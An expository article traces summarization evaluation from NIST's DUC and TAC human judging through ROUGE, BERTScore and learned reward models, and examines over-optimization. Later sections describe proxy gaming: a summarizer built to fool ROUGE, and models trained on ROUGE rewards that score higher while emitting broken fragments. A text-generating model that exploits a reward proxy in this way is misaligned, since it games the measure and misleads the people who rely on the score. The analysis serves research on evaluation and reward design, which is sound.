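# What decades of summarization evaluation reveal about proxy rewards for quality

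## How summaries are judged by people, by formula and by trained models

Automatic summarization condenses one or more texts into a shorter one that keeps the main information. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, using two broad approaches. An extractive system builds its summary from passages in the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive system may use new words, as a person writing an abstract does. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) draws this distinction and describes extraction as easier, because copied sentences keep their grammar and most of their accuracy.

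Having people read and judge summaries carefully is slow and expensive, so since about 2001 researchers have relied on proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for quality. Some proxies count the words that a machine summary shares with a human one. Others are neural networks trained on people's choices between summaries, and developers now use similar networks to train and grade general-purpose language models.

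### Why there is no answer key

Two competent people who summarize the same articles will use largely different words. *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) compared 20 pairs of 50-word summaries, each pair written by two people about the same set of news articles. On average, only 15.1% of the distinct words in a pair appeared in both summaries. Only 6 of the 20 pairs had any run of three words in common.

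The pair with the most overlap dealt with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. One writer mentioned the slow cleanup and a federal indictment on five criminal charges, while the other gave the cost of the cleanup and the 117 miles of beach that stayed oily. They also gave different sizes for the spill, 8.4 and 11.3 million gallons. The pair with the least overlap covered crashes of US military aircraft. One writer made general remarks about how often crashes happen and how the press reports them, and the other gave only a tally of aircraft types by year. Either summary could be right, depending on what the reader wanted.

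Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found much the same in three newer or larger collections. They scored each human summary, which the field treats as a gold standard, by its word overlap with the other human summaries of the same document. The averages fell between 25 and 29 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Even a reader who knows what a summary is for must weigh several qualities against each other. Coverage is how much of the important information the summary includes. Faithfulness means that the source supports every claim in the summary. Coherence is how well the summary reads by itself, and brevity is the reason for summarizing at all. Adding another fact improves coverage but makes the summary longer. Sentences copied from the source are faithful but may not read coherently together, and rewriting them to connect them can introduce errors.

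Success on one criterion also doesn't guarantee success on another. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) report a reanalysis of human ratings from 2004. Language quality and coverage had almost no correlation in those ratings, although a summary did need decent language to reach high coverage. They conclude that a single number cannot fully characterize a system, but almost every proxy produces only a single number.

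### The NIST evaluations

Much of the evidence on how people judge summaries comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2001 NIST began a series of comparisons between summarizers called the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). DUC ran until 2007, and in 2008 the comparisons became a track of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC).

For the first round, ten retired information analysts each chose six sets of about ten news articles. They wrote a 100-word summary of each article and summaries of each set at 400, 200, 100 and 50 words. These were the reference summaries, the human-written summaries that evaluators compare with a machine's. Systems from fifteen research groups then produced summaries of the same lengths.

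To score content, NIST divided each reference summary into small units, about four for a 50-word text. A judge marked how much of each unit's content the machine summary expressed, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), and the mean of the marks was the coverage score. A summary with marks of 4, 2, 1 and 0 would get 1.75. A summary got no credit for including an important fact that the writer of the reference had left out. When one judge scored the same 50-word summaries against two different references, Harman and Over found that the coverage scores differed on average by almost half of the higher score. Scores averaged over 20 sets of articles were much more consistent. Most of the systems that did better with one group of references also did better with the other (the correlation was 0.64), so the method was less reliable for judging a single summary than for ranking systems.

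NIST changed its evaluation method in 2005 because participants wanted a measure that did not depend on one person's summary. *Overview of DUC 2006* (Dang, 2006) describes the mature version. Each system received a question and 25 news articles and had to answer in at most 250 words. NIST cut off anything past the limit and gave no bonus for shorter answers. This rule almost removes brevity as a factor in the comparison, because every system has the same limit and it makes sense to use all of it.

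Assessors then gave three kinds of score, all from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They scored linguistic quality on five questions, which covered grammar, repetition, clear reference (whether the reader knows who "he" is), focus, and structure and coherence. Content responsiveness measured how much of the information in the summary helped to answer the question. Overall responsiveness was a gut reaction to the whole summary, which many assessors found easier to judge by asking themselves how much money they would pay for it.

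The gut-reaction score did not always match the content score. One system's summary on global warming received a 3 for content, "barely acceptable", and a 5 overall, although its last sentence breaks off. Dang took this as a sign that very good readability can raise the overall score of a summary with less information.

To estimate how much each component counted, Dang fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the six component scores that best matches the overall score. The components accounted for about 59 percent of the variation, leaving much of the gut reaction unexplained. The weights also differed between assessors. For one, content had a weight of 0.73 and structure almost none; for another, content had 0.20 and structure 0.53.

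The following year, NIST did not collect overall scores. Dang (2007), in *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*, instead estimated them using rounded weights from the 2006 regression: 0.65 for content, 0.20 for structure and coherence, and small weights for the rest. People still scored the components, but the overall score now came from a formula fitted to earlier human judgments, a modest version of an approach that later became very common.

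A result from TAC shows why NIST scored form and content separately. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task*, by Dang and Owczarzak, describes a baseline that only copied the opening of the most recent article, up to 100 words. Assessors gave it 3.33 for readability, higher than any of the 57 competing runs they rated, which is unsurprising because a journalist wrote the text. Its score on a content measure that credits a summary for facts also found in human summaries was 0.163, against an average of 0.232 for the competing systems.

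Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC, with a few questions about language and coverage, would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort. That is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, which is too slow for a developer who changes a system every week. Lin proposed ROUGE, a family of scores that count the word sequences a summary shares with its reference summaries. A computer can calculate these scores in moments for each new version of a system. NIST began using ROUGE alongside its human assessors in 2004, and researchers have kept using it long after DUC ended. Casola and colleagues found it in 79 percent of the summarization papers they surveyed from recent conferences.

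### Two datasets

DUC had dozens of topics a year, far too few to train a neural network. Two larger collections replaced it, both with human summaries originally written for other purposes.

CNN/Daily Mail consists of news articles and the bullet points that ran with them. It was first built to test reading comprehension. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) describes a collection of roughly a million stories, with questions for testing whether a machine had understood them, and *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) explains that the questions were made from the bullet points. Other researchers then joined the bullet points into summaries. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs. Articles average 781 tokens (words or pieces of words) and summaries average 56. Each article has one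 reference summary, whereas NIST's evaluations had four per topic by their later years.

The TL;DR dataset, named for "too long; didn't read", contains about 3 million posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people who write a long post often add a one-line version of it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reduced it to 123,169 posts, keeping only those on topics that a general reader can follow and with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They restricted summary length to limit its effect on judgments of quality. They preferred Reddit to the news data because simple copying already does very well on news.

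"Learning to summarize from human feedback" defines quality more exactly than most papers do, as how faithfully a summary conveys a Reddit post to someone who can read only the summary. Raters scored each summary's coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, and then its overall quality.

### From comparisons to a training signal

ROUGE needs a reference summary for every text it scores, and its formula was not fitted to human opinion. Stiennon and colleagues, at the AI company OpenAI, instead showed paid raters, whom they call labelers, a post and two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 such choices. A reward model learns from comparisons to give a text a single score, which then serves as a training signal.

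Write x for the post, y for a summary and r(x, y) for the score. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss, a number that it tries to make small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. We can read σ of the difference as the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would choose the preferred summary.

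If the reward model gives the preferred summary 2.0 and the other one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, σ(−1.5) would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred summaries relative to the rejected ones, most strongly for pairs the model ranked in the wrong order.

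This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also have given 0.20, and a single score means nothing until somebody fixes a zero point (Stiennon and colleagues set the average reference summary to 0). The data record which summary the labeler chose but not why, so the reward model can lower the loss by using anything that tends to distinguish chosen summaries from rejected ones, whether or not the researchers would count it as quality.

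The reward model then has a pupil, so to speak. The policy is the text-generating model that developers train to score well. In this case it started as a language model that had already learned to imitate the human TL;DR summaries. It writes a complete summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. But the score alone is not what the policy learns from. The full reward is

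R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to summary y for post x, π_start(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β is a number that the developers choose. Take a summary that scores 2.0 and that the policy now produces with 20 times its original probability. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β at 0.1 the deduction is 0.3 and the reward 1.7. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, and hence the name KL penalty for a cost that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model.

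Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one narrow way of writing, and it keeps the policy's summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that nobody knows how reliable the reward model's scores are on summaries far from its training data.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training of the policy. It samples N outputs for the same input, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy has no influence when N is 1. Its influence grows with N, but so does the number of texts that must be generated to obtain one. Any proxy can be used for scoring, including ROUGE if a reference summary is available.

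### Four links between quality and the trained model

In this kind of training, people judge the quality of summaries, a score approximates their judgments, and developers train a policy on the score. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work.

An evaluation can fail because of how it defines quality. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the best summary in fewer than 48 tokens, but they acknowledge that a shorter or longer one may be better, depending on how one weighs conciseness against coverage. A reader who weighs these differently would find fault with a policy that did exactly what the researchers asked.

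Human judgment can depart from the definition. In an earlier, similar project, labelers thought well of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers closely and checked their work throughout. Their labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on only 73 percent. These figures are about equal given the margins of error, so the labelers probably judged summaries as well as the researchers who wrote the instructions.

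The score can match human judgment poorly, or match it well on ordinary summaries for the wrong reasons. The policy can also find unusual summaries that get high scores but that a person would not rate highly. Better labelers would not have caught any of these problems if nobody had shown them such summaries.

The last failure affects only proxies used for training. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both score the quality of a text, but developers use metrics to monitor a model and reward models to improve it. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share their methods but argues that neither tool can replace the other, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

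A proxy's errors have different effects in measurement and in training. When a proxy is used only to measure, the summaries were written without regard to it, and some of its errors cancel out over many documents, as the effects of the choice of reference largely did in the first DUC. Training pushes a model toward summaries that score high, whether they deserve the score or the proxy overrates them.

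In practice the two uses have never been clearly separate. By 2006 many DUC participants were already tuning their systems to ROUGE on data from past years, and they credited their progress to it. Dang judged that ROUGE still worked as a development tool. NIST's assessors also read the summaries at the end of the year, a safeguard that a policy in training lacks unless someone pays for it.

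## What ROUGE measures and what it leaves out

ROUGE counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N is the fraction of a reference summary's n-grams that also occur in the machine summary, or candidate:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that the candidate also contains) / (all n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. Both measure recall, which is how much of the reference summary the candidate summary recovers. They don't penalize anything else the candidate contains, so the word limits in NIST's evaluations were important.

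ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words,

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

R is recall again, and P is precision, the share of the candidate that matches the reference. With β = 1, the two count equally. For the DUC data, Lin made β so large that only recall mattered.

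Lin's example uses the reference "police killed the gunman". The table gives the scores of five candidates, with β = 1. The first three are Lin's, and the last two extend the example.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
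| officers killed a shooter | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The reference, "police killed the gunman", contains three pairs of adjacent words: "police killed", "killed the" and "the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each contain only the last pair, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores the first higher because it shares three of the reference's four words in the same order ("police … the gunman"), while the second shares only two ("the gunman").

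Accounting for word order helps only to a point. "The gunman killed police" reverses the event but still gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score and half the maximum score on ROUGE-L. "Officers killed a shooter" is roughly accurate but ranks last on all three measures.

When there are several references, Lin's program compares the candidate with each and uses the highest score. This gives a good summary more chances to match, but someone has to write the extra references.

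### Lin's test against human judges

Lin tested ROUGE on summaries from DUC 2001 to 2003, which NIST's judges had already marked for coverage. For each task, Lin averaged every system's ROUGE scores and its coverage marks, and then calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages fell exactly on a rising straight line. Lin tried 17 variants of ROUGE. These are the results for three of them on a selection of the tasks, with all the available references and every word counted:

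| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words (2001) | 12 | 149 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| One article, 100 words (2002) | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words (2003) | 14 | 624 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Several articles, 50 words (2002) | 10 | 59 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Several articles, 100 words (2001) | 14 | 29 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
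| Several articles, 100 words (2003) | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Several articles, 200 words (2002) | 10 | 59 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Agreement with human judgments was very good for summaries of single articles but erratic for summaries of several articles, which Lin attributed to small samples. No variant was best everywhere. ROUGE-2 did well on most tasks but clearly worse than the others on ten-word summaries. Very common words such as "the" and "of" also weakened the agreement. Leaving them out raised the correlation for ROUGE-1 from 0.53 to 0.87 on the 100-word task of 2001.

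These results support a fairly narrow use of ROUGE. Each data point is a system's average over dozens or hundreds of summaries, so the correlations justify ranking systems but don't show whether a single summary's score means much. All the systems in a task wrote to the same length. The human judges marked coverage, which is also a comparison with a reference, and did not mark grammar, coherence or accuracy. Lin showed that counting words shared with a reference ranks systems much as a person looking for the reference's content does.

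ROUGE did much worse when tested on later systems and against other human ratings. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which five people rated each of a set of machine summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles for relevance, faithfulness and two kinds of linguistic quality. ROUGE did not correlate significantly with any of these ratings. Two years later, a larger study with expert raters found similarly low correlations.

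### Shared words and shared information

Researchers rarely say what they think a ROUGE score measures. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined how 50 papers on text generation introduced their automatic metrics. The papers tied ROUGE to a named quality only 11 percent of the time, and that quality was sometimes relevance, sometimes reuse of text, and sometimes grammar and redundancy.

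ROUGE uses shared words as a proxy for shared information, since two summaries with the same facts ought to have many words in common. It can therefore score a paraphrase too low. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the reference "people like foreign cars" and two candidates, "people like visiting places abroad" and "consumers prefer imported cars". The second means nearly the same as the reference, but two standard word-matching metrics from machine translation score the first higher. So does ROUGE-1, by 0.50 to 0.25.

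Their remedy, BERTScore, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural language model called BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. Tokens used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. If the reference has tokens x₁ … x_k and the candidate has tokens y₁ … y_l, and all the vectors have length 1, then

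recall = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

To compute recall, the formula matches each reference token to the most similar candidate token and averages these similarities, each at most 1, over the reference. A candidate that uses "imported" where the reference has "foreign" can therefore still get most of the credit for that word. For precision, the formula matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token and averages over the candidate. The final score combines recall and precision.

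Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and its scores matched human judgments better than those of older metrics did. A translation has to convey everything in the original sentence, so a candidate and a reference should say the same thing, but two good summaries may select different facts. The advantage mostly disappeared on summaries. Gehrmann and colleagues cite two studies in which metrics like BERTScore matched human ratings no better than ROUGE did.

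Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, explain why. Both metrics pair words in the candidate with words in the reference and add up credit for the pairs, so researchers can check where the credit comes from. They used summaries from TAC 2008 in which experts had marked content units, small statements that several summaries can express in different words. Deutsch and Roth calculated how much of each score came from pairs whose two words belonged to the same content unit.

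On average, shared content accounted for 25 percent of the ROUGE-1 score and 15 percent of the BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is a high estimate, because when a word could be paired in more than one way, Deutsch and Roth chose the pairing that gave the most credit to shared content. The other three quarters of the ROUGE score came from words that appeared in both summaries but were used to state different things. For example, two reports of a trial will both contain "the court" and "the defendant" even if they report different verdicts.

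A second analysis sorted the pairs by grammar. Matches between topic words, mostly those in noun phrases, accounted for about 70 percent of ROUGE-1, and matches between very common words accounted for 55 percent. The groups overlap because a noun phrase such as "the court" can contain a common word. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object, the closest this scheme comes to identifying a shared statement, accounted for 2.2 percent of ROUGE-1 and 0.9 percent of BERTScore.

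The 2.2 percent figure surely underestimates shared information. It excludes facts expressed in other ways, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist", and, for ROUGE, any statement whose verb has been replaced by a synonym. The 25 percent from the expert annotations is the better estimate, but shared information still leaves most of the score unexplained.

A metric can correlate highly with human scores without measuring what the judges were judging. Deutsch and Roth calculated a version of ROUGE that used only noun phrases and so contained almost no information about who did what. Across the systems of TAC 2008, its correlation with human scores was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE. People tended to give higher ratings to systems that stayed on the right topic, so a measure of topic was enough to rank them.

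Deutsch and Roth suspect the problem is general. They compared ten other metrics with ROUGE-1 and with a score that experts calculate from content units. All ten agreed more closely with ROUGE-1 than with the expert score, and none matched the expert score much better than ROUGE-1 did. This evidence is weaker, as they acknowledge. Expert annotation is somewhat noisy, so one would expect two automatic scores computed from the same references to agree with each other more than with people.

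A gain in ROUGE can still reflect a real improvement. When Deutsch and Roth compared an early neural summarizer with a stronger one from 2019, ROUGE-1 rose from 39.2 to 41.9, and a score for matching subject, verb and object rose from 5.8 to 7.1. The stronger system did state more of what the references stated. ROUGE ranked the two systems correctly but gave little indication of how much both still had to improve.

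Systems with similar ROUGE scores can also select very different content. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, Hong, Conroy and colleagues collected the output of leading systems on the same 50 sets of news articles. The top six scored within 0.58 points of each other on ROUGE-2, with no significant differences. Yet for each pair of the top three systems, only 8 to 15 percent of the sentences chosen by either system were chosen by both. The selections may have been equally good, but ROUGE can't show whether they were.

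### Content without readability

Even a perfect measure of shared information would not be a measure of quality, because a summary also has to be readable. In *Mind the Gap*, Conroy and Dang (2008) examined what happens when an evaluation scores only content, comparing ROUGE with the five-point content responsiveness scores that NIST assessors gave from 2005 to 2007.

Among the machine systems, ROUGE-2 scores correlated strongly with the assessors' marks, at 0.83 in 2006 and 0.88 in 2007. But assessors gave every system significantly lower marks than the human summarizers, while the best systems' ROUGE scores showed no statistically significant difference from human scores. A developer who looked only at ROUGE would therefore have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

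Conroy and Dang traced part of the gap to unfinished last sentences. Many systems filled the 250-word limit and stopped mid-sentence. In 2007, the 15 systems that finished their last sentence averaged 2.79 for content, and the 17 that broke off averaged 2.46. Their ROUGE-2 scores, 0.098 and 0.092, did not differ significantly. ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs, so a few missing words hardly change the score, but they evidently bothered the assessors.

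The assessors caused some of the gap, however. The same people wrote reference summaries and judged summaries, and they gave their own summaries higher marks than other people's (4.88 against 4.61 in 2005). They were also supposed to ignore poor language unless it reduced the information conveyed, but in 2007 the systems' content marks had a correlation of 0.60 with their marks for grammar and 0.71 with those for focus. So the content marks partly reflected readability, which they were not meant to measure, and ROUGE was failing to predict that part.

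Conroy and Dang fitted a weighted sum of several ROUGE scores to the 2006 content marks and applied it to 2007. Across human and automatic summarizers together, its correlation with the content marks was 0.92. Adding human readability marks, for grammar and focus, raised the correlation to 0.96, but ROUGE was invented to avoid the expense of human judges.

None of these systems was designed to exploit the omission, but Jonas Sjöbergh built one that was, described in *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool* (2007). The summarizer used a Markov model of the source text, a table of which words tend to follow which, and picked words greedily to raise its score. Its output got high ROUGE scores, although no human reader would have considered it a good summary. As the title implies, later versions of ROUGE were harder to fool. The result still matters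 because it shows that word overlap alone doesn't protect against nonsense. Ordinary systems copied whole sentences from journalists, so their summaries were at least locally readable whether or not anyone measured readability.

### Why researchers kept using it

Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the field's main conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and that 69 percent reported no other metric. By then critics had been pointing out ROUGE's faults for well over a decade.

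The simplest reason researchers still use ROUGE is convenience. It is fast, it gives the same score every time, and the standard datasets already supply the references. Yang and colleagues call this habit "metric inertia" and think the datasets sustain it, because when each article comes with one gold-standard summary, measuring overlap with that summary is easiest. They analyzed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that ROUGE and BERTScore still dominate the automatic evaluation of summaries. Researchers mostly report newer metrics alongside the older ones.

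The second reason is comparability. A new system's score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of earlier systems, and those were in ROUGE. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the program has many settings. It can remove common words, reduce words to their stems, cut summaries at a set number of words or bytes, and report recall, precision or a combination of the two. Hong and colleagues found three papers that gave the ROUGE-1 recall of the same system, the winner of DUC 2004, as 30.8, 38.3 and 39.1 percent. That 8.3-point spread is larger than the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst of the twelve systems they tested with fixed settings. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the usual combination of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L became popular through a 2015 paper and had no empirical basis. Later studies found that counting runs of three or four words agreed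 better with human ratings.

The pressure to publish also favors ROUGE. Summarization researchers told Ehud Reiter, who has studied computer-generated text since the 1980s, that a new model with poor ROUGE scores was almost impossible to publish, whatever the human evaluations showed. *Why is ROUGE so popular?* also describes a student who had trouble accepting that some summaries were badly flawed, with many invented statements, because their ROUGE scores were good and every paper the student had read used ROUGE.

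Reiter knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is, and describes a study that suggests it may not. Researchers timed doctors as they corrected machine-written notes of consultations. The best predictor of correction time was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, with a correlation of 0.55. All seven versions of ROUGE did worse than this crude measure. The result comes from one medical task and may not hold for news, but unlike the DUC validation, the study tested how useful the texts were in practice.

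ROUGE survived largely because it suited the researchers who published with it. They had reason to adopt it because it could rank the systems of the early 2000s, and few of them had to show that it could still rank the systems they were building.

### What a reward model leaves behind and what it can bring back

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model that takes a post and a summary as input, without a reference summary. This avoids several of ROUGE's faults.

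A system's ROUGE ranking can depend on which human summaries are used as references. Casola and colleagues took collections with several human summaries per document, picked one at random for each document, and ranked the same systems by ROUGE, repeating this 100 times. The rankings agreed only weakly to moderately. Some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated, so systems near the top with one set of references tended to be near the bottom with another. Evaluating without references avoids this problem. It also avoids penalizing a summary for paraphrasing or for including an important fact that the reference writer left out.

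ROUGE also can't give a summary credit for being better than the human one it is compared with. Casola and colleagues asked three raters to judge nine summaries of each document, some by people and the others by four language models. The raters chose the summary by Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, as the best one 17 percent of the time, and any given human summary 9 percent of the time. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, points out that comparing a text with a human one makes no sense if the text is expected to be better. A reward model can in principle rank two summaries that are both better than anything a person wrote for that document.

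The model needs the source post for this, but it can be given the post without depending on it. The training loss doesn't require the score to reflect a comparison of the summary with the post. If the wording of a summary is usually enough to predict which one a labeler chose, the model can reach a low loss while making little use of the post.

Noun phrases alone ranked the TAC systems almost as well as full ROUGE because topic and quality happened to be correlated in those summaries. A reward model can rely on the same kind of coincidence, since it can use anything that distinguishes chosen summaries from rejected ones.

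This problem occurs in practice in evaluation metrics that use neural networks. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kaster and colleagues of several metrics that, like BERTScore, use BERT. Their designers wanted to avoid relying on word overlap, but the scores were still sensitive to it, and the metrics scored sentences with similar words but different meanings too highly. Another study from that year tested metrics by changing texts in 34 ways, such as jumbling the words or altering numbers. Metrics trained on human ratings tended to do better than the rest, but even the best were not fully robust. These metrics are smaller models than today's reward models, and most still compare a text with a reference. The results therefore show that training on human judgments can leave surface preferences in place, but not how strong those preferences are in any current system.

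Evidence from large models is less direct. Yang and colleagues gathered published comparisons between people and LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to rate or compare texts. The typical correlation with human ratings was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Like ROUGE scores, a judge's ratings can evidently match people's views of which text is better without reflecting their reasons. Researchers have also kept the habit of trusting a convenient score. Only 37 percent of the papers that used LLM judges reported checking them against human ratings.

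A reward model trained on people's overall choices takes readability into account, which ROUGE did not, and so repairs the fault that Conroy and Dang found. But its single score doesn't separate content from pleasant prose. If readability influenced NIST's assessors even when they were asked about content, it will influence labelers who are asked which summary is better.

ROUGE has one advantage over a reward model because its weaknesses follow from a formula that anyone can read. Sjöbergh used the formula to plan an attack on ROUGE, and Deutsch and Roth used it to trace scores back to individual pairs of words. A reward model's criteria are spread over millions or billions of learned parameters, so researchers have to guess which surface features raise its score and then test each guess.

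## What happens when a metric becomes the training target

Over-optimization means pushing a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while true quality falls. Ordinary measurement error doesn't have this effect. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Anyone who picks texts with high scores picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much of the apparent gain is real:

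expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

The two V terms are the variances of quality and of error. If quality has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, a text that scores 4 points above average will be about 3 points better than average. The proxy overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better text, no matter how strongly one selects for it. Quality can fall only if the proxy's errors are especially large, or biased upward, among the highest-scoring texts.

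### Training on ROUGE

Summarization researchers encountered over-optimization before they had reward models. Developers used to train a summarizer only to predict each next word of a reference summary, then grade its output with ROUGE. In the mid-2010s, researchers began training text generators directly on the metrics used to grade them. Gehrmann traces this practice through machine translation, image captioning and summarization.

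The best-known case in summarization is *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which used ROUGE-L as a training reward. During training, the model wrote two summaries of each CNN/Daily Mail article, one by sampling words from its own probabilities and the other by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it got the higher ROUGE-L score, and less probable otherwise. Five crowd workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

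| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst human ratings. Its summary of an article about the Formula One driver Jenson Button starts with a sensible sentence and ends "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary scored 41.58.

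The likely reason is that ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a fragment such as "The race." can add a match without completing a sentence. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Their remedy was to train on both goals at once, with the loss

L = γ L_reward + (1 − γ) L_imitation

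L_reward is low when the model favors summaries with high ROUGE-L scores, and L_imitation is low when it gives high probability to the human reference summaries. The mixed model used a γ of 0.9984. Because γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, this value doesn't mean that imitation counted for almost nothing. The mixed model gave up a little under half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and raters scored it above the other two models on both questions.

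Some training on ROUGE improved the summaries, but training on ROUGE alone made them much worse. Three models are too few to show how quality changes with the amount of ROUGE training, and they also differ in the kind of training. Still, readability fell by 2.58 points while the ROUGE score rose, so the experiment does distinguish over-optimization from noise.

### Better rewards from questions and ratings

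In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) looked for a better training target than ROUGE and built a reward from question answering. They hid a name in a sentence of the article and had a question-answering model try to recover it from the summary. A summary earned a high reward if the model found the right name and gave it a high probability. The reward needs no reference summary, because the questions come from the article.

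They first tested the idea as a metric, on the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The question-answering model's confidence had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. For ROUGE-L the figures were 0.13 and 0.18. Scialom and colleagues then combined ROUGE-L with two question-answering scores, using weights fitted to the human ratings, and trained summarizers on the result. Three English speakers judged summaries of 50 articles:

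| Reward added to the baseline | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone damaged the summaries even more here than in the earlier experiment. They often began reasonably and turned into nonsense as they grew longer. The fitted reward improved relevance with almost no loss of readability, although it barely changed ROUGE-1.

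All of these models used a mixed objective, including the one that scored 2.14, so some imitation in the training doesn't guarantee readable text. But for the question-answering rewards, Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which by the formula gives imitation much more weight than 0.9984 does, so part of those models' readability may come from imitation rather than the better reward. The two question-answering models make a fairer comparison because they shared this setting. ROUGE-L had a third of the total weight in one and less than a quarter in the other, and the model with less weight on ROUGE-L was a full point more readable.

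In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with each summary rated by five crowd workers. ROUGE had ranked whole systems well in the DUC tests, but it did badly at telling apart individual summaries of the same article, which a reward has to do. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 scored as good, only 39 percent were good by the human ratings. For the learned reward, which uses the article and the summary but no reference, the figure was 56 percent.

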